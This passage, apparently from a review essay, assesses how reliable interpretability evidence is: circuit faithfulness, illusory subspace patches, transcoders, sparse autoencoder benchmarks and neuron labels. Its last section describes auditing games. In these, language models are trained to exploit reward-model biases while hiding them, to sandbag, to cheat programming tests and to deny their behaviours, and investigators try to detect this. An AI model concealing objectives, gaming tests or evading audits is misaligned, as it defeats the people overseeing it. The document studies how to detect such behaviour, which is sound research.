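Geng and colleagues attribute the problem to what they call context distortion. The circuit's components normally receive signals from the rest of the network, and replacing those signals changes what the components compute. A circuit may score well because it still works when those signals are replaced, rather than because it contains the network's usual mechanism.

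To test this explanation, they selected 100 misranked pairs in which the loss was at least half a point and the error appeared on both sets of prompts. For each pair, they tried up to 50 random ways of restoring some of the full network's signals outside the circuits. For 96 pairs, at least one restoration made the better circuit rank higher on faithfulness on both sets of prompts. For 60 pairs, restoring about 5 per cent of the groups of connections was enough.

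This is good evidence that the replaced signals contributed to these errors, since the circuits stayed the same. But the researchers selected the cases and searched for a restoration that worked, so 96 per cent is not the success rate of a typical restoration. The restored signals may also give a circuit information that it could not compute alone. Geng and colleagues therefore present the procedure as a diagnosis rather than a better score.

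Q, which measures behaviour on new prompts, has a limitation too. A circuit can't run unless something replaces the missing signals, and Q uses resampled values. The rise to 53.4 per cent on Greater-Than therefore shows that zeroing and resampling rank circuits differently, and Geng and colleagues treat resampling as the standard. Some evidence supports this choice, since the known *InterpBench* circuits score between 97 and 100 per cent on Q, and circuits generally score lower as more of their connections are swapped out. But Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit can give the same answers as the network without sharing its mechanism.

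### A change that works through an unused pathway

Researchers often want to find something more specific than a component, such as where a network stores the position of a name. They look for a direction in the space of activations and replace only the part of the activations that lies along it. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows how this can produce the expected output for the wrong reason, using a network with three hidden units:

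- Unit 1 equals the input but has no connection to the output.
- Unit 2 is connected to the output with a weight of 2, but equals 0 for every input.
- Unit 3 equals the input and is connected to the output with a weight of 1.

The network therefore returns its input, using only unit 3. The units are (1, 0, 1) for an input of 1 and (5, 0, 5) for an input of 5. Suppose we run the network on 1 and insert the values from 5, but only along the direction that combines units 1 and 2 equally. Unit 1 differs by 4 between the inputs and unit 2 by 0, so the replacement adds 2 to each. The units become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

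This is exactly the output we would get by replacing unit 3, although unit 3 never changed. The replacement used the variation in unit 1, which has no effect on the output, to activate unit 2, which the network never uses. The matching output could therefore mislead us into thinking we had found where the network stores its input.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* recommends removing the disconnected part of the direction and repeating the replacement. In this example only unit 2 is left, and it is 0 for both inputs, so the effect disappears. A similar effect would have been evidence against an illusion. Researchers can also check how much the activations normally vary along the connected part of the direction, and here they don't vary at all.

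The same thing can happen in a language model. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) discusses a direction in one of GPT-2 small's MLP layers. Replacing the activations along it reduced the logit difference on IOI by 46.7 per cent, whereas replacing the layer's entire output increased it by 8 per cent. A much larger effect from a partial replacement than from a complete one is a reason to suspect an illusion, but it isn't proof, because a direction that the earlier researchers had validated also had a larger effect than a complete replacement at the same place. Checking the size of the change in activations doesn't reveal an illusion either, because a replacement along one direction never changes them by more than a complete replacement would.

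According to *Whose Effect Is It?*, a published reply to the illusion argument holds that such effects can still be meaningful. I think this is right if the goal is to control a model. In the three-unit network, the replacement does set the output to 5, and someone could use it to do that. An intervention proves that a particular change to a particular network had a particular effect on the tested inputs. It doesn't prove that the network normally produces its output in the same way, and in this example we know that it doesn't.

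### Circuits traced in a substitute network

Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes a circuit built from them hard to read. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) therefore traces circuits in a substitute model, which replaces the original's MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder. The transcoder is a network trained to predict the layers' outputs using features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature can contribute to the output of its own layer and every later one.

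For an 18-layer language model, the largest substitute predicted the same next token (a word or part of a word) as the original on 50 per cent of a varied set of prompts, which excluded those where the original was wrong or very confident. To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues fix the attention patterns and add the substitute's errors back in, so that its output matches the original model's exactly. Because these steps guarantee the match, it isn't evidence that the mechanisms are the same. The traced circuit also doesn't explain why the model moved information between particular tokens, because the attention patterns are fixed.

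The evidence comes from a further intervention, in which Ameisen and colleagues change the original model's activations in the direction of a feature and check whether the other features and the output respond as the traced circuit predicts. They found broad agreement, with some exceptions. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* describes this check as useful because the original model's response could differ from the prediction. But the features still belong to the substitute, so the check reduces the problem without removing it.

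*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) gives a simple example of how the mechanisms can differ. The original network returns the absolute value of each number in a list, using |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A transcoder trained on random lists learns the same two operations for each number.

Olah then made 5 per cent of the training examples the same list: three ones followed by zeros. The transcoder learned a new feature that activates on this list and produces the whole answer at once. Training rewards having few active features, so it favours using one feature here over three. The transcoder's answer is right, but the original network processes this list like any other.

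The difference appears when we change the input slightly. In the original network, each output depends on only one input, but the memorised feature makes each of the three outputs depend on all three inputs. When Olah added a penalty for such differences during training, the feature disappeared. Olah calls the work preliminary and expects a perfect match to be undesirable in real models.

A substitute for a model could match all of the model's outputs and still compute the answers differently. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that the substitute for a 0.6-billion-parameter model predicted the same token as the original 98.7 per cent of the time on prompts from the study's own task. The paper concludes that the substitute's quality can't explain why one kind of circuit was missing, but the match rate alone doesn't justify this conclusion.

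*Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates the problem in a network whose weights were set by hand to determine whether a differs from b and c differs from d. The network's first layer makes the two comparisons, and its second checks that both are true. The cross-layer transcoder reproduced the network's outputs for all 16 possible inputs, but it had learned a lookup table in the first layer and used no second-layer features. Using a separate transcoder for each layer preserved the two steps.

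The researchers attribute this to the penalty that keeps features sparse. Letting an active feature write to N layers raises the penalty by a factor of only about √N, whereas using N separate features raises it by a factor of about N. A reader objected that the difference matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs. The researchers replied that two methods of multiplication can agree on every input and still be different computations.

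They also found conflicting circuits in Gemma 2, a 2-billion-parameter language model from Google, when it completes a phrase from a common software licence with the word "sell". With separate transcoders, the circuit combined a small amount of memorisation with general features for lists of present-tense verbs and for words about selling. With a cross-layer transcoder, the circuit looked like memorisation alone. Changing the verb features made the model predict "selling" instead of "sell", and had a similar effect on a licence they had invented.

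That intervention is evidence that the verb features can affect the output in more than one context, but it doesn't show that Gemma normally uses them to complete the real licence. The researchers accept that the model may have memorised the phrase, and that the separate transcoders may have introduced steps the model doesn't take. They propose testing this by blocking the information that passes between the relevant layers of the original model. Doing so in the hand-built network broke the computation, as it should if the second layer needs the result of the first.

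## Do good scores show that extracted features are real?

A substitute for part of a network can reproduce its outputs using features that the network doesn't have. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can have the same problem. Researchers rarely know the true features, so they judge SAEs almost entirely by proxy scores.

### What training rewards

An SAE's encoder computes the coefficients h₁ to h_M from the activations a, and its decoder combines the features' directions into a reconstruction â. Training adjusts both parts to minimise the average, over many activations, of

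‖a − â‖² + λ(|h₁| + |h₂| + … + |h_M|).

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a sparsity penalty weighted by λ. Some newer designs drop the penalty and limit the number of active features directly. TopK keeps the k largest coefficients for each input, and BatchTopK keeps k per input on average.

An accurate and sparse reconstruction doesn't show that a dictionary contains the network's own directions. The case for this method depends on the superposition hypothesis, which says that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept a direction and using only a few at a time. If so, a dictionary of those directions would give an accurate and sparse reconstruction, but other dictionaries could too. Neither term in the formula measures what the network does with its activations, and a wrong dictionary can even score better than the right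 one.

Suppose a network has one direction for "dog" and another, at right angles to it, for "golden retriever", which is active only when "dog" is. Each has a strength of 1. For a golden retriever, an SAE with these two directions needs two coefficients of 1, so its penalty is 2λ. If we replace the second direction with one halfway between the two, a single coefficient of √2 rebuilds the same activations exactly, and the penalty falls to about 1.41λ. The penalty for other dogs stays the same, so training favours the second dictionary, even though its "dog" feature is inactive for golden retrievers. Researchers call this feature absorption, and *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) cites it as a known difficulty with hierarchical concepts.

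### The usual scores

Most comparisons between SAEs use a standard collection of tests called SAEBench, which includes the following:

- *Explained variance* is 1 minus the reconstruction error divided by the variance of the activations. It is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always predicting the average.
- *Sparse probing* selects the k features most closely associated with a concept, such as French text, and trains a simple classifier on those features alone. High accuracy with a small k suggests that a few features capture the concept.
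- *Automatic labelling* uses one language model to describe a feature from passages that activate it, and another to predict from the description which new passages will do so.
- *Targeted probe perturbation* (TPP) trains a classifier for each of several related classes, such as professions. It then removes the N features that matter most to one classifier and measures how much more this harms that classifier than the others.
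- *Spurious correlation removal* (SCR) trains a classifier on biased data, for example data in which every doctor is a man. It removes the N features most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears.
- *RAVEL* tests causal editing. It replaces some of the feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", then checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language.

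### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, first tested whether an SAE that reconstructs activations well has found the right features. They made artificial 100-dimensional activations, each the sum of about 20 features from a known set of 3,200. They then trained four kinds of SAE with the correct dictionary size and number of active features, and counted a true feature as recovered if its cosine similarity with some learned direction was above 0.8.

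When every feature was equally common, a BatchTopK SAE explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features. The task was possible, since a TopK SAE recovered 99.9 per cent of them. When some features were much more common than others, as seems to happen in real networks, all four kinds of SAE explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features. TopK recovered 43 per cent, nearly all of them common ones.

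For real language models, where nobody knows the true features, Korznikov and colleagues instead compared ordinary SAEs with three versions that could learn much less:

- In the *frozen decoder*, the features' directions are random and training cannot change them.
- In the *soft-frozen decoder*, training can change each direction, but only within a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random starting point.
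- In the *frozen encoder*, random weights determine which inputs each feature responds to most. Training sets only the threshold for activation and the decoder.

The table gives their results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2, averaged over three training runs. Sparse probing uses a single feature, and guessing would score 0.5.

| Version | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing (RAVEL) |
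|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues summarise these results by comparing the fully trained SAE with the best of the three restricted versions on each score. The best restricted version scored 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, 0.73 against 0.72 for editing, and 0.87 against 0.90 for automatic labelling, but no single version did this well on all three. Across all the layers and models they tried, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. But its advantages were usually small, which weakens the case for treating a high score as evidence that training found the network's features.

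The restricted versions are also less random than they may sound. In the soft-frozen decoder, training can move a direction a long way towards a feature even when it can't reach it. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any starting direction lying close enough to a given feature to reach it is below 1 in 10³¹⁵, but a direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of about 0.6 to a feature at right angles to that point. Tightening the limit from 0.8 to 0.95 lowers this second similarity to about 0.31. The probing score then fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68, so these scores seem to depend little on how closely the directions match any feature. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the scores rather than a verdict on SAEs, and suggest that anyone proposing a new design should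 train the three restricted versions alongside it.

Researchers can also randomise the network instead of the SAE. Korznikov and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which SAEs found features in transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing. The text may already contain sparse patterns that a random network largely preserves, or the random network may create or strengthen them. Some features of trained models clearly come from learned computation, but an average score over thousands of features doesn't show which ones. Similarly, probes could read sentiment from random copies of BERT, so their success didn't show that training had put it there.

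### Testing the scores on known features

*SynthSAEBench* provides a larger and more realistic set of artificial activations. It combines 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. Trees contain 10,880 of the features, and a feature in a tree can be active only if its parent is. For example, "golden retriever" can be active only if "dog" is. Features with the same parent are never active together. The SAEs in the standard test have room for only 4,096 features, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect a language model to have more features than any SAE trained on it.

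Two scores measure how well the learned features recover the true ones. The first pairs learned directions one-to-one with true directions and averages the similarity of the pairs. The second, an F1 score, measures how consistently each learned feature is active when its true counterpart is and inactive otherwise.

Matryoshka SAEs, which train the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the activations without the rest, recovered the features best despite poor reconstruction. Matching pursuit SAEs, which choose their active features one at a time, reconstructed the activations best but recovered the features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso represented the same features in fewer dimensions, the matching pursuit SAEs reconstructed the activations better but recovered the features less well. Anyone choosing between these designs by explained variance would therefore have picked the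 one that was worse at recovering the features.

The best SAEs reached an F1 of about 0.88, compared with 0.97 for simple classifiers trained on the activations with correct labels. SAEs trained on real language models also tend to do worse than such classifiers, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar result when it moved away from SAE research.

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, used these artificial activations as one of three tests of the SAEBench scores:

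1. Score the same SAE five times with different random seeds. The results should barely change.
2. Score SAEs repeatedly while they train. The scores should generally rise, and should separate different SAEs by more than they fluctuate.
3. Score 35 SAEs trained on the artificial activations. The ranking should agree with how well each SAE recovered the true features.

In the table, variation is the standard deviation as a percentage of the average score. The last column gives the rank correlation with the average similarity of the paired directions.

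| Score | Variation between repeats | Trend during training | Correlation with true recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 1 feature | 1.2% | rises | +0.70 |
| SCR, 10 features removed | 4.4% | falls for two of four SAEs | +0.65 |
| SCR, 500 removed | 6.2% | falls for all four | −0.64 |
| TPP, 10 removed | 39% | rises | −0.03 |
| TPP, 500 removed | 2.8% | falls for all four | +0.60 |

Chanin recommends against using SCR or TPP. Both have acceptable results in some cells of the table, but neither passes all three tests at any setting. Even at its usual setting of 10, SCR scored 11 of the 35 trained SAEs higher than a perfect SAE built from the true directions and activations.

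The most reliable score was sae-probes, a version of sparse probing that varied by only 0.2 per cent between repeats. Chanin attributes this to its use of 113 datasets instead of five, and to tuning each classifier by cross-validation, which means checking different settings on data held back from training. It separated four very different SAEs well, but separated four variants of the same design poorly. Among those variants, a different one came first in each of three rounds of training on nine of the SAEBench scores, so a ranking from a single round would mostly have reflected noise.

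In their comparison with partly random SAEs, Korznikov and colleagues reported a gap of 0.03 on sparse probing. According to Chanin, ordinary sparse probing is noisy enough that two single runs must differ by about 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. Korznikov and colleagues averaged over three runs, which is more precise than a single run, but a small gap on this score is still weak evidence that two SAEs are equally good.

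A further control shows that some scores depend on only half of the SAE. Chanin shuffled the decoder of an SAE trained on Gemma 2, so that nearly every feature had another feature's direction. The sae-probes score stayed at 0.88 and the labelling score at 0.79, because both depend only on when features are active, which the encoder determines. RAVEL, which uses the decoder to write edited features back into the network, fell from 0.70 to 0.29. The best score in the audit therefore doesn't show whether an SAE's directions are right.

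This makes the frozen decoder a poor control for probing and labelling, because its encoder was free to learn. The frozen encoder is a better control, and it did noticeably worse. It scored 0.64 on probing, compared with 0.72 for the fully trained SAE, and only about 30 per cent of its features had labelling scores above 0.7.

### How far results on artificial activations carry over

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso regard their benchmark as a minimum standard. SAEs rely on concepts being directions that add together, which is true by construction in the artificial data, so a design that fails there is unlikely to work on a real model. They also note that several of their results match earlier findings in language models, including the strengths and weaknesses of Matryoshka and matching pursuit SAEs. This is encouraging, but they knew about many of these problems when they chose the structure of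 the data, and a different structure might reproduce them too.

Nobody knows how many features a language model has, how often they occur together, or whether they are all single directions. Researchers who build artificial test data have to make assumptions about these properties, and their assumptions can change the conclusions. When Chanin varied how often and how strongly the artificial features were active, the correlation between SCR and true recovery ranged from +0.90 to −0.10. Each new setting had only five trained SAEs, so the exact values are uncertain, but a score that depends this much on unknown properties of the data is hard to trust on a real model.

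TopK recovered far more features than the other designs on the artificial data, but on Gemma 2 its partly random versions again scored close to the fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that its advantage came from the simplified setting. That may be right, but the evidence on Gemma consists of the same scores they had found could not confirm that features are real. TopK could have recovered more of Gemma's features without these scores showing it.

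### Scoring a label

Researchers usually give a feature or neuron a label, such as "pets", and test the label by using it to predict when the unit will be active. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, found that 19 earlier studies with very different procedures all compared how active the unit is on each input with whether the label applies to that input. The studies differed in where the labels came from and in the formula used for the comparison.

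A label's score depends heavily on the formula used. Oikarinen and colleagues imagine a neuron that is active for pets, and six pictures showing a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. If we measure the share of pictures activating the neuron that fit the label, "animal" gets a perfect score, just like "pet". If we measure the share of pictures fitting the label that activate the neuron, "dog" gets a perfect score. Intersection over union divides the number of pictures that both fit the label and activate the neuron by the number that do either. It gives 1 for "pet", 0.67 for "dog" and 0.5 for "animal".

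They turned this into two checks. The *missing labels test* starts with a correct label and removes it from a random half of the inputs it applies to, and the *extra labels test* adds it to random inputs until twice as many have it. A sound measure should give a lower score in both cases. Only five of the 18 measures passed: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, intersection over union, and the area under the precision-recall curve. To save money, researchers often use a sample in which half the inputs were chosen because they strongly activate the unit, and correlation failed on such a sample.

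Most of the failures occur because units are rarely active. Suppose a feature is active on 100 of 100,000 passages, and an overly broad label covers those 100 and another 100. The label is wrong half the time it applies, and its intersection over union is 0.5, but it is still correct for 99.9% of passages.

The labelling test that Korznikov and colleagues used has much the same weakness. It measures a label's accuracy on 50 passages that activate a feature and 50 random ones that don't. The broad label in this example would wrongly cover only about one in a thousand of the random passages, so it would nearly always get a perfect score. A labelling score of 0.90 or 0.87 can therefore show that a label is roughly right, but not that it is precise.

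Oikarinen and colleagues also tested the measures on units whose correct labels are known, such as the final-layer neurons of an image classifier, which each produce the score for one class. Correlation was best at ranking correct labels above incorrect ones. But the units with known labels are mostly outputs, and researchers most need help with units in the intermediate layers.

A label can predict a unit's activity perfectly and still leave out what the unit does to the output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 that pushes the model towards the word "John", both for a question about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of when the neuron is active doesn't mention John. Someone who looked only at the inputs might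 think the neuron mixed computer security with religion, although its effect is the same in both cases.

To score a label that describes a unit's effect, researchers have to intervene, for example by switching the neuron off and checking whether the model becomes less likely to output "John". The two kinds of label describe different things, so a high score for one is little evidence that the other is accurate.

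### Are single neurons understandable after all?

Researchers turned to SAEs largely because, as Anthropic (2023) noted, many neurons respond to mixtures of unrelated inputs. A well-known example is a neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published in October 2026, Cammarata argued that the field had misread this evidence. The essay attributes the confusing neurons in Inception v1's later layers to problems with its architecture and to weak tools for studying it. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 per cent were after improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data. For language models, Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons have one main job when positive and negative activations are counted separately.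 Cammarata calls all this a working hypothesis.

If it is right, researchers may not need an SAE at all. That would remove one of the main problems in this area, because a neuron is part of the network being studied and can't be an artifact of the SAE. The neuron's label would still need testing. A neuron is "easily interpretable" if people can make sense of it, but that only makes the label plausible until someone tests what it predicts.

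The more technical companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), includes tests of this kind. It compares neurons with random directions and evaluates descriptions partly by how well they predict a neuron's activity. It also measures how many neurons a model needs. In one Qwen model, Tigges and colleagues kept only the most active 7.8 per cent of the neurons in the parts of the network selected for each token, and the model's prediction error rose by just 2.9 per cent.

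inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, objects that this figure comes from a single model. The post allows the same 2.9 per cent rise in error and asks how many neurons 23 models need. In the Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number needed per token grows about twentyfold. Explaining a prediction by a large model could therefore mean keeping track of a great many neurons, even if each is easy to understand. The post doesn't contradict the claim that most neurons have one main job, because a network can use many simple parts.

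Shone and Dunlap judge neurons by what they contribute to the output, and test their hypotheses by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. They find that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron could still contribute unrelated concepts in different contexts, so this figure neither confirms nor refutes Cammarata's 90 per cent estimate. They also find that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although most of those neurons represent concepts related to the fact.

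All of this evidence provides only known behaviour, the weakest grade of ground truth. Researchers can measure exactly when a neuron is active and how switching it off changes the output. These measurements can refute a label, but they don't reveal the whole mechanism. Whether two concepts are "unrelated" is also partly a matter of judgement. A stronger test would apply the same labelling procedure to networks with known circuits, such as those in *InterpBench*.

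The choice of inputs is another limitation. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) praises the work from Cammarata's group but notes that one original reason for studying networks this way was to anticipate harmful behaviour in unfamiliar situations. A label that predicts a neuron's activity on ordinary text may fail on the inputs that produce such behaviour.

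Neurons already seem fairly useful. In Shone and Dunlap (2026), *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, neurons selected using their labels generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models given extra training.

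## Do interpretability tools find behaviour planted in a language model?

In an auditing game, one team trains a hidden behaviour into a language model, and another team tries to find it without knowing what it is. Researchers can then grade a tool by its uplift:

uplift = success rate with the tool − success rate of the same investigators without it.

If investigators find the planted behaviour in 30 per cent of attempts without the tool and 40 per cent with it, the tool's uplift is 10 percentage points.

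The first team can tell whether the investigators' answer is right, which nobody can do for most labels on neurons or features. But this is only known behaviour, the weakest grade of ground truth, because the team doesn't know how the weights produce the behaviour it planted. A large uplift shows that a tool led investigators to the right answer, but the tool's account of the model's internals could still be wrong, for instance if a mistaken description led them to ask a good question.

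### A hidden objective

Several later studies reuse the game from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). The game's objective concerns reward models, which score a language model's responses during training as a substitute for human judges. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how researchers planted it in a version of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5:

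1. They trained the model on invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. One was a preference for recipes containing chocolate, and another was an aversion to advice to see a doctor.
2. They trained it to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

To win, investigators had to discover that the model's odd habits all exploited supposed flaws in reward models. Noticing the chocolate was not enough.

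The researchers know which habits they trained, but they need further evidence to show that a single objective lies behind them. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model using Meta's Llama 3.3. The rebuilt model also exploited five biases that appeared in the documents but not in the second stage of training. This suggests that the habits share a cause, though it doesn't reveal the mechanism.

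Three of the four human teams in the original game found the objective. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, access to the training data was crucial to success in this and later versions of the game. An investigator who can search that data may come across the Oxford study.

A human team can search a model for planted behaviour only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) therefore gave the task to AI agents, which can start afresh each time. A single agent found the behaviour in 13 per cent of attempts, and often failed because it fixated on an early idea. Combining the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42 per cent.

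The agents could succeed with an SAE trained on data that included the invented documents, but failed with one trained on data without them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that SAEs may therefore work here as a complicated way to search for incriminating documents. That would still help a developer who has the data, though not much if the harmful examples were very rare or if no particular documents were responsible.

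### Putting activations into words

Two newer tools produce descriptions in English. An activation oracle is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, put placeholders in the oracle's prompt next to a question such as "What is this person's favourite food?". If h is the oracle's own activation at a placeholder and v is the activation to explain, they replace h with

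h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖,

which adds v after scaling it to the same length as h. They train the oracle on about a million examples. Some ask about the instructions a model received, some ask yes-or-no questions about a text, and the rest require the oracle to predict the words before or after the activations.

One study tested an oracle on 20 versions of Google's Gemma 2, each trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier tool that reads a model's internals. The oracle had never been trained on activations from models with secrets.

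*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle may pass an evaluation by reconstructing the surrounding text from the activations and answering from that text alone, without finding anything a reader of the text would miss. The secret-word test guards against this because the word isn't in the text. However, Karvonen and colleagues report that their oracles often guess wrongly and don't express uncertainty, so a user can't easily tell the correct 21 per cent of answers from the rest.

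A natural language autoencoder describes an activation without being asked a question. One copy of the language model, the verbaliser, turns an activation h into a short text. Another copy, the reconstructor, turns the text back into an activation ĥ. Training minimises the average of ‖h − ĥ‖², the same reconstruction error that researchers use for SAEs. This objective does not require the text to be true or even readable. *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders* also discusses this weakness. To make the text readable from the start, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train both copies on summaries written by another Claude model.

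The researchers then checked whether the descriptions were a private code between the two copies. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French barely harmed the reconstruction, so the copies seem to rely mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words. As training improved the reconstruction, the descriptions also became more informative on five tests in which the researchers knew something the activation should contain.

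But the descriptions also made many false claims about the text the model was reading. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, so better reconstruction did not make individual claims more trustworthy. In one case, the description of a passage about Korean historical records named a source that the passage never mentioned. Claims were true more often when they were about general themes rather than specific details, or when they recurred at several neighbouring positions.

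Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then gave the tool to an automated investigator in the Marks game, where the investigator had no access to the model's training data. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the investigator won 12 to 15 per cent of the time with the tool and less than 3 per cent without it, even when it had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the investigator got the model to show one of its odd habits, such as putting chocolate in a recipe, and found descriptions that linked the habit to known biases of reward models. An SAE trained only on general data did not reliably help.

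This is a real improvement, but the set-up makes it hard to tell where the tool's information came from. The verbaliser began as a copy of the audited model, so its weights already contained information from the invented documents, and it may have used that information as well as the activation. This would be legitimate in a real audit, where developers could also copy the model, but it weakens the claim that the description shows what the activation encodes.

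The researchers also chose a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. At a later layer, the descriptions often mentioned particular biases but not reward models. An investigator studying an unfamiliar model would have no such earlier work to guide the choice of layer.

### More behaviours and more tools

Testing tools on one hidden objective is a narrow basis for choosing between them. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3, including flattery, invented citations about AI safety and a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in two ways, training some models on example conversations and others on documents describing the behaviour. They then trained the models not to admit to the behaviour, either using only examples of evasive answers or using a method called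 KTO, which also penalised admissions. This gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, which could chat with each model and use one additional tool. It made ten guesses after each investigation, and a separate language model counted the investigation as a success if any guess was right. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated this 16 times for every combination of model and tool.

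With chat alone, the investigator succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time. The best tools only questioned the model, in ways that ordinary chat doesn't allow:

- *Text completion* removes the chat format and has the model continue a piece of raw text. It raised success to 58.0 per cent.
- *User sampling* has the model write the user's next message instead of its own. It reached 53.2 per cent.
- *Prefilling* fixes the first words of the model's answer. It reached 51.6 per cent.

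These figures come from versions in which a helper model wrote a varied set of prompts and ran them all. When the investigator had to write the prompts itself, the same three techniques scored between 34.5 and 35.0 per cent, no better than chat. The questioning tools' success therefore depended heavily on how the researchers packaged them. Better packaging might also improve tools that read the model's internals, although Sheshadri and colleagues had already put considerable work into filtering those tools' output.

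The tools that read or changed internals included SAEs, activation oracles and steering, which adds a chosen direction to the activations. On models trained on documents and given the milder training against admissions, these tools raised average success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models trained with KTO, they lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points. One steering tool, meant to make models more honest, reduced success across all 56 models to 22.3 per cent. It often made models admit to faults they didn't have, which misled the investigator.

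The training method affected the results as much as the choice of tool did. Averaged over all the tools, the success rate was 51.3 per cent on the easiest group of models and 22.2 per cent on the hardest group, whose models were trained on conversations and then with KTO. On that group, no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 points. Text completion did best on models trained on documents, probably because continuing raw text resembles their training.

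A tool can give low uplift even when its output is right, because the investigator may not use it well. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. An SAE revealed features related to competitive programming, but the investigator responded with generic questions about puzzles and missed the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. The investigator made good use of the evidence on a model biased against AI regulation. It succeeded in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone, 8 with an SAE and 14 with an activation oracle. With the helper, text completion and prefilling each led to 15 successes.

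The scoring also does not account for false alarms, since every model has a planted behaviour and nine wrong guesses carry no penalty. A real auditor has to recognise harmless models too. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), investigators could not reliably distinguish harmless models from models trained to hide their abilities.

### When the model explains itself

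If the right prompt can reveal a model's rule, an interpretability tool may add nothing to careful questioning. *Pando* controls for this with 720 small models based on Gemma 2. Each outputs yes or no to a question such as whether to buy a car, given ten named facts about it. The output follows a decision tree that uses one to four of the facts. For example, a model might output yes only if the car is red and has more than 200 horsepower.

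A third of the models learned to explain their true rule, a third to give no explanation, and a third to state a false rule based on unrelated facts. The investigator receives a model's answers to ten random inputs, with or without a tool's output for the same inputs. One language model proposes a rule from this information, and another applies the rule to 90 new inputs. The table shows the percentage of these predictions that matched the model's answers, with 90 per cent confidence intervals of about 2 points either way.

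| Information given with the ten answers | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Plain gradient | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

RelP, a relative of the gradient method, scores how much each fact contributes to the answer. The logit lens converts activations from intermediate layers directly into predicted words. When the model explained itself truthfully, its explanation helped most. Otherwise, only RelP and the plain gradient clearly helped. RelP was much better at identifying the relevant facts. For models that gave no explanation, it raised the F1 score for naming these facts from 61.6 to 78.4 per cent, but the investigator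 often still got the thresholds wrong.

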